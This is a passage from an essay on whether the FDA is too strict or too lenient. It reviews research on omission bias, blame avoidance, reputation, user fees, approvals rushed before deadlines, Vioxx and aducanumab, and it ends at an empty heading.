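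In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb dispute the standard reading of the vaccination studies, asking in their subtitle "Where's the 'omission'? Where's the 'bias'?" A survey on whooping cough vaccine gives reason to ask. It went to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the vaccine, and 103 replied. The 43 who had refused the vaccine or planned to were more likely than the other respondents to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating. A parent who refuses because of that belief isn't showing a bias, even if the belief is wrong.

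It is also unclear which of a regulator's choices counts as doing nothing. Before 1962 the FDA had to act to keep a drug off the market, but since then a drug has needed the agency's approval before it can be sold. If omission bias matters, that change alone should have made the same officials stricter.

The FDA's attitude to "off-label" prescribing, in which doctors use an approved drug for a purpose the agency has not reviewed, fits this explanation. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite a 2001 survey of office-based doctors which found that 73% of such uses had little or no scientific support. They report that the agency rarely intervenes. It tolerates weak evidence when a doctor makes the decision, but demands strong evidence when it makes the decision itself. The law may partly explain this, since Congress gave the FDA control over what firms sell and claim but left the practice of medicine largely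 to doctors.

### Politicians who would rather avoid blame than win credit

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver extended the argument from psychology to elections. He argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, so politicians who help one group and hurt another equally will lose more support than they win. Weaver concluded that politicians often care more about escaping blame for unpopular results than about claiming credit for popular ones.

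This explains why a senator would rather investigate a harmful drug than demand faster approvals. An injured patient has lost something, whereas a patient still waiting for a drug has only missed a gain, often without knowing it.

Weaver also listed ways politicians protect themselves. They keep awkward choices off the agenda, pass decisions to somebody else, find scapegoats, or spread responsibility so widely that nobody can be singled out. They may even give up their discretion, for example by letting a formula set pension increases. Congress had passed the decision about each new drug to the FDA, and the FDA tried to spread the responsibility further. Seidman quotes an official who said the agency sought outside advice as "a means of widening the base of decision-making", because the responsibility was too heavy for it to bear alone. Such advice can improve a decision as well as protect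 the person who makes it.

Weaver drew his evidence from American politics and wrote about elected politicians, who answer directly to voters. Applied to drugs, his argument implies that fear of blame should also make officials slow to withdraw a drug, because patients who depend on it would experience its removal as a loss. Critics of the FDA rarely mention this. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suspect that it happened with the diabetes drug Avandia, which stayed on the American market after a newspaper reported an association with 83,000 heart attacks. They point out that agencies dislike admitting mistakes and that patients may prefer to keep the drug they are taking. The link to heart attacks was disputed, and the FDA relaxed its restrictions on Avandia in 2013, so the agency may have been right to keep it. But the example shows that the same motive could make an approval body strict before approval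 and lenient afterwards.

### Why an uncertain risk attracts more blame

Viscusi and Zeckhauser combine several of these ideas. They believe the FDA gives too much weight to harm by action and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. They add a third cause, ambiguity aversion, a dislike of risks whose size is unknown.

An experiment that Viscusi published in 1999 shows how this can lead to more deaths. He asked 91 American state judges to imagine running a drug company that had to choose between two contrast agents, substances given to patients before a scan. The old one killed 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was 1 in 150,000, but some scientists thought the risk was zero and others thought it could be as high as 1 in 50,000. Although the old agent would be expected to kill about three more patients per million, 57% of the judges chose it. Most of them explained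 that a familiar risk would bring less legal liability if somebody died.

The judges were predicting how juries would behave, and they knew juries well. But they were not regulators, and FDA reviewers can't be sued for negligence over an approval. The judges' answers are good evidence that decision-makers expect more blame for uncertain risks, but weaker evidence about what the FDA does.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser explain the reason with the example of a drug whose side effect has an average risk of about 1%. The true risk might be 10% or 5% (each with a 5% chance), 1% (a 17.8% chance) or 0.1% (a 72.2% chance). After patients have used the drug for a while, everybody will know the true risk, and the agency will withdraw the drug if that risk is 5% or more. Patients should prefer this drug to one with a known risk of 1%, because it has a 90% chance of staying on sale, and its average risk in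 that case is under 0.3%. But an official who approves it has a 10% chance of having to withdraw it later. The drug with the known risk carries no such chance, so an official who fears embarrassment will prefer it.

They also recall running a training course in decision analysis for FDA officials in the early 1980s. They asked why the officials did not want to use estimated risks when the evidence was uncertain, and the most common answer was that the officials did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide. This account came more than thirty years later, but it agrees with what Schmidt and Miller reported.

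The dislike of uncertainty may not extend to patients who are very ill. In a survey of 266 business owners and managers in coastal North Carolina, Viscusi and a colleague found that respondents avoided uncertain risks when the average risk was low but preferred them when it was high. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggest that a patient with an 80% chance of having a fatal cancer may find hope in the doctors' disagreement about that figure. Such patients would want the FDA to take chances that healthy voters would reject.

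### Carpenter on reputation and the value of waiting

Daniel Carpenter accepts that FDA officials worry about their reputation, but he does not think this makes them irrational or always pushes them towards refusal. He developed the argument in *Reputation and Power*, which he outlined in 2007 and published in 2010. In his account, the FDA has so much power over drug companies because its reputation inspires both praise and fear. It has to maintain that reputation with several audiences at once, including Congress, doctors, scientists, drug companies and patients.

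These audiences judge different things. *Drug Kingpin* (2010), a review of the book by the former FDA physician Henry Miller in Issues in Science and Technology, summarises the parts of reputation that Carpenter distinguishes: an agency can be admired for getting its decisions right, for technical skill, for following proper procedure, or for compassion and independence. Approving a deadly drug damages most of these at once, while keeping a drug from dying patients damages the agency's reputation for compassion. According to a former FDA employee who reviewed the book for Asterisk, Carpenter judged that attacks on the agency for keeping drugs from dying cancer and AIDS patients changed its behaviour far more than complaints about drug lag had.

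Miller was not persuaded by the book, which he thought gave little insight into what motivates regulators. He repeated that a harmful approval can end a career while a delayed drug is "usually a nonevent". But he described two cases in which, by his account, the pressure came from politicians. The FDA approved a doubtful female condom after the health secretary told it that delay was unacceptable, and it looked hard for reasons not to approve a hormone for dairy cows because Vice President Al Gore disliked the product. Reputation explains both cases better than a fixed fear of approving products.

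Carpenter had already built a mathematical account of delay in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002). It treats drug review as an optimal stopping problem, in which somebody must decide when to stop collecting evidence and act. The regulator begins with an estimate of the drug's quality based on similar drugs. Test results then arrive over time and move the estimate. If *m* is the average quality of similar drugs, *s* is the variance among them, *X* is the sum of the results up to time *t*, and *v* is the variance of the random noise per unit of time, then:

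estimated quality = (*m*/*s* + *X*/*v*) / (1/*s* + *t*/*v*)

The fraction's denominator grows with time, so each new result moves the estimate less than the one before. At every moment the regulator can approve the drug, which satisfies patients and the firm, or wait for more information, which angers them. Approval is hard to reverse because withdrawing a drug publicizes the agency's mistake. The regulator therefore approves once the estimate passes a boundary where further evidence is no longer worth the wait. The boundary is high at first and falls as there is less left to learn.

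A regulator with no fear of blame would also have such a boundary. In the earlier example, the drug has a 10% chance of being bad. Suppose that each extra year of testing would expose half of all bad drugs, but the delay would cause 8 deaths. The first year has a 5% chance of preventing 400 deaths, so it would save 20 lives on average, and the regulator should wait. If the drug passes, the chance that it is bad falls to 5.3%. A second year would then save about 10.5 lives on average, so the regulator should wait again. If the drug passes again, the chance falls to 2.7%. A third year would save only 5.4 lives on average, fewer than the 8 lost to delay, so the regulator should approve the drug.

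The regulator in this example has a cut-off of a 4% chance of harm, far below the 20% cut-off for one that must decide immediately and permanently. If it held back a drug with a 5% chance of harm, an outsider might suspect cowardice, even though it counts every life equally.

Fear of blame changes the result because it makes delay seem less harmful to the official than it is to patients. If the official gives the 8 lives lost each year only a tenth of their full weight, the boundary drops to 0.4%, and the drug needs five years of extra tests instead of two. The argument justifies only delays that produce evidence.

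Carpenter tested the theory on about 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were faster when the disease had received more press coverage and when the richest organisation representing its patients had more money. One would expect this if complaints make waiting more damaging to the agency. Another possible explanation is that wealthy organisations form around diseases whose drugs are easier to judge.

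Viscusi and Zeckhauser's advice to try uncertain drugs sooner also rests on the value of information, so they disagree with Carpenter mostly about whether approval can be undone. If the agency in the example could detect and withdraw a bad drug after 40 deaths instead of 400, the first year of extra testing would be worth only 2 lives, and immediate approval would be better. Carpenter's regulator cannot rely on withdrawing a drug that quickly. Whatever Avandia's true risk, its history suggests that withdrawal can be slow and contentious even when critics claim many victims.

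### Leaver's minimal squawk

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009), by the economist Clare Leaver, studies regulators who have the opposite problem. These officials want to serve the public but also want to look competent. An interest group that knows the facts can expose their mistakes by complaining, or "squawking", so they lean towards whichever decision will keep that group quiet.

Leaver's main example is the state commission that sets electricity prices. A utility knows its own costs better than the commission does, just as an AI developer knows its own model better than an approval body does. If the commission sets the price too low, the utility complains and can show that the commission was wrong. If the price is too high, the utility says nothing, and households don't know enough about its costs to realise they are overpaying. A commissioner who is unsure can therefore hide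 a possible mistake by setting a high price, even if nobody has bribed him or promised him a job.

To test this, Leaver compared state commissions with different terms of office. Commissioners with short terms need to protect their reputations for the next appointment, so they should be the most anxious to avoid complaints. She found that commissions with longer terms reviewed electricity prices more often and that household bills were lower in those states. She argued that this fits her theory better than the usual view that companies gradually win over their regulators, because longer terms would give companies more time to do so. States that choose long terms may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

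Senators in the 1970s thought the FDA had the problem that Leaver later described. At the 1974 hearings, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader said that industry put 1,000 times more pressure on the agency than consumer groups did. A drug company knows enough to complain about a refusal, but it will also need the FDA's permission for its next drug. According to the critics' page, this makes drug companies unwilling to challenge the agency. Some mistaken approvals also become public because patients are injured, whereas an electricity price that is slightly too high causes no injuries that a doctor would notice.

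### Who can see the mistake and complain

These theories disagree about what officials want, but agree that officials respond to the people who can detect an error and make trouble over it. A bias towards caution therefore arises when the people harmed by a wrongful approval can see what happened and those harmed by a wrongful restriction cannot, and is not inherent in approval.

| Error | Who can see it | Pressure on officials |
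|---|---|---|
| Approving a drug that causes a rare, distinctive injury | Doctors, families and the press | To refuse or delay |
| Approving a drug that adds to a common illness | Researchers with data on many patients | Weak until a study appears |
| Refusing a drug wanted by organised patients | The patients and the firm | To approve |
| Discouraging a drug that nobody then develops | Almost nobody | None |
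| Setting an electricity price too low | The utility | To raise the price |
| Setting an electricity price too high | Almost nobody outside the utility | None |

The direction of blame can also change without any change in the law, as it did when AIDS patients organised and began to protest. Their protests could speed up the review of existing drugs, but could do much less for patients who needed a drug no company had tried to develop, because those patients had no product to demand.

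## 1987 to 2012: AIDS protests, user fees and the effects of faster review

The FDA approved AZT, the first drug for AIDS, in March 1987, less than four months after the manufacturer applied. The drug was highly toxic, but the evidence for it was unusually strong. In a trial of 282 patients, 19 patients taking a placebo died, compared with one taking AZT. Almost everyone with AIDS could then expect to die of it, so an official who feared blame and one who only wanted to save the most lives would both have approved the drug.

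AZT did not cure anyone, and patients wanted the drugs still in trials. Unlike most people harmed by slow approval, they knew which drugs they were waiting for.

### The protests and the new rules

AIDS activists argued that people with a terminal illness would accept risks that the FDA normally refused to allow. They smuggled unapproved drugs in from Mexico and disrupted scientific conferences. In October 1988 a large crowd demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters near Washington, chanting "No more deaths!" Henninger, who wrote most of the Wall Street Journal's editorials on drug regulation in the 1980s, says in *Drug Lag* that newspapers had usually supported the agency's caution but began to take the patients' side. Carpenter's 2002 study linked faster reviews to press coverage and wealthy patient organisations, and AIDS patients gained publicity and became organised within a few years.

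The FDA had already begun to change its rules. In 1987 the agency made it easier for seriously ill patients to take experimental drugs outside a trial, an arrangement known as expanded access. Few firms had much reason to take part. According to Henninger, the doctor had to write a treatment protocol and submit it to a review board, insurers often refused to pay, and the firm could charge no more than its costs.

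Later in the month of the demonstration, the FDA issued a second rule, which allowed faster development of drugs for life-threatening diseases with no satisfactory treatment. The FDA must have drafted the rule beforehand, so the demonstration can't have caused it, although the wider campaign may have.

The rule with the longest reach was accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992. It let a firm win approval on a surrogate endpoint, meaning a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit but is not itself the benefit. A cancer trial could measure how long a tumour took to grow, for example, instead of waiting to see how long patients lived. In return, the FDA could require further trials after approval or restrict the drug to certain specialists. (Whether the later trials confirmed the benefits is a separate question, which researchers could answer only years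 afterwards.)

These rules don't prove that the FDA had been too strict before. A dangerous drug does less harm when the patients would otherwise die within a year. In the earlier example, the highest acceptable chance of harm was 20%. If the same drug were for patients close to death, a bad outcome might shorten their lives by months instead of decades. If that reduced the loss ratio from 4:1 to 1:1, the highest acceptable chance of harm would rise to 50%. An agency that cared only about lives would therefore relax its rules for these patients and nobody else.

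The FDA did roughly that. Grabowski and Wang note in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* that the special rules mainly covered AIDS and certain cancers, and that the agency justified them by explicitly weighing medical risks against benefits. According to Asterisk, Carpenter thinks the FDA was responding skilfully to a new audience while keeping its principles and power, rather than surrendering to protesters.

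### The 1992 user-fee law

The special rules did not cover most patients, and drugs still reached them slowly. Henninger cites a study of 46 drugs that the FDA approved in 1985 and 1986. It found that 72% had already been available abroad, on average 5.5 years earlier. By the late 1980s a typical new drug took more than 12 years to get from the laboratory to approval, including 2.6 years of FDA review.

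In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which required firms to pay the FDA a fee with each application. By 2004 the fee for a drug with clinical data had reached $573,500. The FDA had to spend the money on reviewing new drugs, and in exchange it accepted review deadlines. It was to complete 90% of its reviews within six months for "priority" drugs, which promised a significant advance, and within twelve months, later reduced to ten, for the others.

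The deadlines required the FDA to make a decision, but not to approve the drug. The agency could meet a deadline by telling the firm that the drug was approved, that it would be approvable if the firm fixed certain problems, or that the evidence was insufficient. An official who feared only approving a harmful drug could therefore have met every deadline by refusing more applications.

The fees greatly increased the FDA's resources. According to the National Academies' *Resources for the Drug Safety System*, congressional funding for new drug reviews stayed roughly flat after 1992, adjusted for inflation, so the growth came from fees. The agency used them to hire more reviewers. The economist Mary Olson points out that the fees also made the agency depend on the industry for part of its budget. In *How Have User Fees Affected FDA*, she estimates that they increased review speed by 50%. The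 arrangement lasted only five years at a time, so a poor record on deadlines could have made Congress or the industry less willing to renew it.

Approval times had been falling before the law, so it did not cause all of the later improvement. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, found that approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002. They attributed about two thirds of this fall, or six to seven months, to the fees and deadlines. Much of the effect came in the first five years.

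The drug lag eventually disappeared. The former FDA employee who wrote for Asterisk reports that in recent years the agency has reviewed drugs faster than any other in the world. He also thinks it became better at its job because it had more staff and met firms early to explain what evidence it wanted. In 1982 a rejection surprised the biotechnology company Genentech, which had not asked whether the FDA would accept the measurements in its trial. Avoiding such mistakes saves time without lowering the standard of evidence.

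### Setting the gain against the harm

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated how much sooner drugs had reached the market because of the law's faster reviews, then valued the extra time on sale. By their estimate, firms gained $7–11 billion in profits and patients gained $7–20 billion in consumer surplus, the measure Peltzman had used for the 1962 law, for a total of $14–31 billion.

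To compare this with the harm, Philipson and colleagues converted the money into years of life at $100,000 each, which gives 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They then counted every life-year lost to drugs that firms had submitted under the law and that later left the market for safety reasons. They assumed that none of these drugs would have been approved under the old system, and arrived at about 56,000 life-years. They described this as an extreme upper bound, since some of the drugs would surely have been approved anyway, and it was still less than half of the lowest estimate of the gain.

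The gain and the harm are less comparable than they appear. The gain is a sum of money, part of it company profit, converted into life-years. It is not based on a count of patients who lived longer because a drug came early. Philipson and colleagues also used an alternative value of $300,000 for a year of life, which reduces the gain to about 47,000 to 103,000 life-years. The upper bound on the harm falls within that range.

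A more serious fault is that the estimate of harm relies on reports of suspected drug injuries that doctors, patients and firms sent to the FDA, and most injuries are never reported. Underreporting is worst for drugs that make a common illness more frequent, as the painkiller Vioxx did with heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues used the reports to estimate that Vioxx had killed 1,349 people.

In 2005 David Graham, a drug-safety expert at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease. They compared heart attacks among Californian patients who had taken Vioxx with those among patients who had taken similar painkillers, and extended the result to the whole country. If 44% of those cases were fatal, as in their calculation, even the lower figure means nearly 39,000 deaths. At the 16.2 years per death that Philipson and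 colleagues assumed, those deaths amount to about 627,000 lost life-years, or eleven times Philipson and colleagues' upper bound for all the withdrawn drugs together.

Another FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of the deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and it does depend on whether Californian patients resembled the rest. But the estimate would have to be more than ten times too high for the upper bound to hold. It is still uncertain how much of the harm the user-fee law caused. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, after a six-month priority review, and nobody has established that a slower review would have kept it off the market, so we can't say whether the law saved more lives than it lost.

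### Faster review and reported side effects

Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, tested whether serious reactions were more common with drugs that the FDA had reviewed quickly than with similar drugs that it had reviewed slowly. Her data covered 310 drugs approved from 1990 to 2001 and the serious reactions reported in each drug's first two years. She adjusted for how widely patients used each drug, how ill they were, how novel the drug was, whether it carried a severe warning, and other factors.

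A review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more serious drug reactions and 11% more deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the US health agency that helped pay for Olson's study. Once Olson had accounted for review speed, whether a drug had come through the user-fee system made little difference. This is some evidence against the suspicion that the FDA became lenient because the industry was paying it.

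The benefits of earlier access could still outweigh an increase of this size, depending on how many lives the drug saves and how many deaths go unreported. The 310 drugs had 17,797 reported deaths between them, or about 57 each, so 11% more is about six deaths per drug. If a drug saves 100 lives a year, getting it ten months earlier saves about 83. But if only 6% of such deaths lead to a report, six reported deaths represent about 100 real ones, more than the number of lives saved. The reporting rate may be higher for deaths, and some people whose deaths were reported would have died without the drug. Many new drugs save no lives, and for those even a small increase in deaths is hard to justify.

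Grabowski and Wang used the same kind of reports but found no association between the length of a drug's review and the number of serious reactions, after adjusting for novelty, use and several other factors. Their study covered drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002, including biological drugs, which are made from living cells.

The two studies disagree even though both counted reactions over roughly the first two years on sale and made many of the same adjustments. Olson's sample included more drugs from before the user-fee law, when reviews were longest, which may have made an effect of speed easier to detect. Or her adjustments may not have accounted for the FDA's tendency to hurry the drugs that were riskiest to begin with. The effect of review time on its own is probably modest, since it disappears when competent researchers make slightly different choices.

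There is good reason to expect faster review to have only a modest effect on safety, because a longer review does not add patients to the trials. Grabowski and Wang observe that the final trials usually include several thousand people and would not normally detect a side effect that occurs in one patient in a thousand. In a trial that gives 3,000 people the drug, about three would have the side effect, too few to distinguish from coincidence.

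Waiting does help if patients elsewhere are taking the drug in the meantime. Both studies found more adverse reactions when a drug's U.S. launch followed its launch abroad more closely. During the drug lag, American officials could learn from patients in Europe, but only because other countries were willing to approve drugs first.

### The rush before the deadline

Carpenter suspected that the deadlines were causing mistakes. With the medical student Evan Zucker and the doctor Jerry Avorn, he collected the approval times of all new drugs from 1950 to 2004 and published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* reports that after 1992 approvals began to bunch in the two months before a deadline, which had not happened in the previous four decades. A drug was 2.7 times as likely to be approved in those two months as in the two months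 after.

In the original results, firms were also three times as likely to withdraw drugs approved in the rush from the market as drugs approved at other times, and twice as likely to discontinue at least one form of them. Carpenter and his colleagues checked whether the rushed drugs had been harder cases, and found that they were no more likely to be the first of their kind, to have gone to an outside advisory committee or to treat illnesses that often put people in hospital.

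The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency's deputy drug director, Douglas Throckmorton, also objected that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs in the "rush" were typical and were being compared with unusual ones. Drugs approved well before the deadline might be safer because they were easy to judge.

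Carpenter admitted mistakes that the FDA had pointed out, but said the agency's own records also contained errors. He then published corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later had severe safety problems, against 5% of the comparison drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

The two sides seem to have counted different things. Olson's data include about 250 drugs approved under the user-fee law by 2001, so 88 can't be the vast majority. The counts may differ because the FDA gets a new deadline whenever a firm resubmits a rejected application, so an approval long after the first deadline may fall just before a later one.

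The main finding survived the correction, but it rests on few drugs. Fifteen per cent of 88 is 13 drugs, and the comparison rate would have produced four or five. Moving a handful of drugs from one group to the other would change the result substantially. The finding is more persuasive alongside a survey of FDA reviewers by the health department's inspector general in the early 2000s, in which 18% reported that they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations about its safety, efficacy or quality. In a fuller analysis published in 2012, Carpenter and another group of colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. They also found signs that the deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review. When Congress renewed the fees that year, the new agreement in effect gave the FDA two more months to review most new drugs.

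### Why the findings can all hold

The user-fee law gave the FDA more reviewers and punished it for being late. Both changes made reviews faster, but there is no reason to expect them to have had the same effect on safety.

A hypothetical agency has 100 applications. Seventy need 8 months of work and thirty need 14, and each one first spends 6 months in a queue. The average application takes 15.8 months. If the agency hires enough staff to eliminate the queue, the average falls to 9.8 months, and reviewers still do the same amount of work on each drug. A ten-month deadline then lowers the average by only another 1.2 months, all of it from cutting short the reviews of the thirty drugs that need 14 months of work.

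The thirty hurried drugs now take ten months and the others still take eight. If hurrying leads to mistakes, the longer reviews will have the worse safety record. A researcher who looked only at length might conclude that speed was harmless, even though the deadline had caused harm. So Grabowski and Wang could be right that shorter reviews were no more dangerous in general, while Carpenter and his colleagues were right about the drugs hurried to meet a deadline. Olson's result is consistent with both if some of the older, slower reviews had also given the FDA time to learn from patients abroad.

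The example also shows why the harm might grow quickly as deadlines tighten. With a deadline of 14 months, nobody would have to hurry. At ten months, 30 reviews lose four months each, and at seven months all 100 lose some time. Carpenter and the political scientist Justin Grimmer reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of deadlines. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that doubling the penalty could at least quadruple the resulting error.

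### What the new incentives changed

The bunching of approvals in the sixth and tenth months is the best evidence from this period that incentives affect an approval body's decisions. Evidence about a drug is no more likely to become convincing in those months than in others, so officials were responding to dates that the law had made important.

More surprisingly, they responded by approving drugs. If fear of approving a harmful drug had been their only motive, the deadlines should have led to a rush of refusals. Carpenter argues that missing a deadline, or disappointing people as it approached, damaged the FDA's reputation. Investors, financial analysts and patient groups followed the dates and criticised the agency if it was late. According to Asterisk, many of the patient groups were by then professional organisations with funding from drug companies, so the pressure no longer came only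 from patients trying to stay alive.

None of this shows whether the FDA ended up closer to the right balance. It made fewer wrongful restrictions in the form of delay, and it probably made some wrongful approvals that it would have avoided with a little more time. Carpenter concluded that Congress should rely less on deadlines and pay for more staff. That seems sensible, since more reviewers can shorten the queue without forcing anyone to decide too early. But Congress introduced the money and the deadlines together, so nobody knows how much faster the FDA would have become with the money alone.

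The deadlines also applied only after a firm had submitted its application. Development before that took more than nine years, and the FDA's demands for evidence during that time helped determine how much a drug cost to develop. Henninger put that cost at $54 million in 1976 and $231 million by the time he was writing, both in 1987 dollars.

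## 2004 to 2026: the case that the FDA is not too strict

On 30 September 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that about 20 million Americans had taken. Merck had been testing whether the drug also prevented growths in the bowel. In that trial of about 2,600 people, 46 of those taking Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 of those taking a placebo. The difference appeared only after 18 months. Thalidomide had deformed ten babies in the United States, whereas Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease there.

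Four years earlier, in a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, patients on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen must protect the heart. The FDA had to negotiate a change to the label because it could not order one, and the label did not mention the finding until April 2002. Graham told a Senate committee in November 2004 that the agency could not protect the country from another Vioxx. One of his reasons was that the officials who approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, and acting meant admitting a mistake. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suspected the same motive in the case of Avandia.

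In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order label changes, require further studies after approval, and restrict how doctors used risky drugs. It also told the agency to search the medical records of millions of patients for side effects instead of waiting for doctors to report them. The resulting system, Sentinel, is best suited to drugs like Vioxx that make a common illness more frequent.

According to Asterisk, the share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006. The number of new drugs the agency approved also fell, from 36 in 2004 to 18 in 2007. Fear of blame may explain some of the drop in approvals, but Vioxx was also a good reason to look harder for heart risks, and the yearly count depends on what firms submit.

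### Faster than Europe and Canada

The drug-lag argument began with medicines that reached British patients years before American ones, but by the 2000s this was no longer the usual order. Nicholas Downing and colleagues at Yale compared drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and found a median review time of 322 days at the FDA, 366 at the European Medicines Agency and 393 at Health Canada. Of 190 drugs approved in both the United States and Europe, 121 reached the American market first. For 2011 to 2015, they found medians of 306 days at the FDA and 383 at the European agency. Later annual comparisons by the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a London research group, found a European median of about fourteen months and an American median usually under a year.

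Critics can reply that the FDA's requirements also affect the years of development before review. Firms tend to apply first in the United States because it is the largest and best-paying market, which helps explain why so many drugs are approved there first. The figures do refute the claim that the FDA is slow to review applications. But Europe's agency now requires similar trials, so comparing the two agencies can't show whether both require too much.

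The lag persists for some medical software. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* cites a review that found 97% of artificial intelligence devices for eye disease were available in the European Union and 8% in the United States. A program for reading chest X-rays can report 124 findings abroad but five in the United States. The two doctors who wrote the article disclose ties to the program's maker, Harrison.ai, and the FDA had rejected the company's petition for an easier route. Their figures, like Wardell's count of missing drugs, can't show whether the products were worth having, and the article doesn't review the medical evidence as Wardell did.

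Critics also point to Richard Pazdur, who had run the FDA's cancer drugs office since 1999. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts that he had a reputation for obstruction until his wife developed ovarian cancer in 2012. He then described himself as a "regulatory advocate", and approval times for cancer drugs fell. If her illness caused the change, his earlier decisions had probably given dying patients too little weight. But approvals may also have sped up because Congress created a faster route for "breakthrough" drugs that year and because cancer drugs were improving.

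### What becomes of approved drugs

Downing and other colleagues followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By 2017, 71 of them (32%) had a new safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a boxed warning (the most serious kind) or a public alert. The first problem typically emerged about four years after approval. Such problems were more common among drugs approved just before a review deadline, as Carpenter had found, and among those with accelerated approval.

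Only three of the 222 drugs left the market, although these figures are sometimes quoted as if a third of approvals were mistakes. A warning often makes a good drug safer to use, because doctors learn which patients should avoid it. But the 1.4% withdrawal rate does not prove that the FDA is too strict, because harmful drugs can stay on sale for years and an average over all approvals reveals little about the drugs that only just passed.

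The evidence that these drugs help patients is weaker. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who studies drug regulation, and two colleagues examined 93 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval by 2017. Later trials had shown longer survival for 19 of them. In 2024 he and two other colleagues reported on 46 uses given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for 20 of these uses, but the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without that proof.

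A drug that has not been shown to lengthen life may still do so. Patients in a comparison group often switch to the new drug when their tumours grow, which shrinks any difference in survival. Keytruda, now the best-selling cancer drug, won its first approval from a trial with no comparison group. Patients with months to live might reasonably accept a drug with an even chance of being useless if its side effects are mild. But many cancer drugs have severe side effects, and patients can't weigh those against a benefit nobody has measured.

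### Aducanumab and the pressure to approve

The FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease, in June 2021. Biogen had stopped both of its main trials in 2019, when an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. After more data came in, the company reported that the higher dose had slowed patients' decline by 22% in one trial but had not helped in the other. None of the eleven outside advisers who considered the favourable trial in November 2020 thought it was sufficient evidence. The FDA approved the drug anyway because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Scans showed swelling or small bleeds in the brains of about four in ten patients on the higher dose.

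Three of the agency's advisers resigned, including Kesselheim. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, declined to pay for the drug outside trials, and European regulators refused to approve it. Biogen abandoned it in 2024. Congressional investigators criticised FDA staff for working unusually closely with the company.

Millions of families wanted a treatment, patient organisations had campaigned for this one, and a refusal would have been front-page news. An official who feared only a wrongful approval would have followed the advisers anyway, so the decision fits Carpenter's account of an agency with several audiences better than the idea that the agency always fears approving products.

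In 2016 the Cato Institute cited the FDA's delay in approving eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, as a typical case of the agency wrongly restricting a drug. Later that year the head of the FDA's drug centre overruled her staff and approved it despite limited evidence that it worked.

Defenders of the aducanumab decision point to lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, which slowed decline by 27% in a large trial and won approval in 2023. Using amyloid as a guide was therefore more reasonable than it seemed in 2021. But lecanemab's success doesn't show that aducanumab works, and the aducanumab case doesn't answer the critics' point about drugs that have no organised supporters.

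### What required trials produce

A firm whose product already sells well has little reason to test whether it works, because a good result may raise sales a little but a bad one can destroy them. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence, argues that the FDA has increased public understanding of drugs by making firms invest in research and documentation. The agency also analyzes the firms' data itself, and its findings sometimes contradict theirs.

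After 1962 the FDA also had to judge the efficacy of drugs already on sale. By 1984 it had ruled on about 3,300 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. Many were minor or outdated, but doctors had been prescribing them for decades, which counts against Peltzman's assumption that steady prescribing shows a drug's worth.

Shorter tests can also mislead. In 2017 the FDA described 22 products that had looked promising in mid-stage trials and then failed in larger ones, mostly because they did not work. The FDA had earlier approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppress irregular heartbeats, and doctors gave them to heart attack survivors in the hope of preventing sudden death. In a government-funded trial reported in 1989, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo. Until then, neither the firms nor the doctors had learned from experience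 that the drugs raised the risk of death.

Strict standards may also deter firms from submitting weak products, although Carpenter and Ting's model implies that they deter some good ones too. According to Asterisk, the FDA also helped turn practices such as randomised trials from an academic idea into the normal way to develop drugs.

Critics argue that the information from a trial isn't always worth the delay and expense, particularly when patients die waiting or when a drug's likely sales won't pay for the trial. They would gather more of the evidence after sale. The history of off-label prescribing suggests that much of this evidence would never be gathered, since most off-label uses lacked good evidence even after years of practice. Allowing earlier sale only while a trial continued would partly address this problem, but accelerated approval already does roughly that, with the results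 Kesselheim found.

The claim that strictness earns public trust has less support. Confidence in the FDA collapsed after Vioxx, which fits the claim. But Asterisk dates one of the sharpest falls in the agency's reputation to the years after it authorised effective Covid vaccines in record time, based on large trials.

### How to count the invisible graveyard

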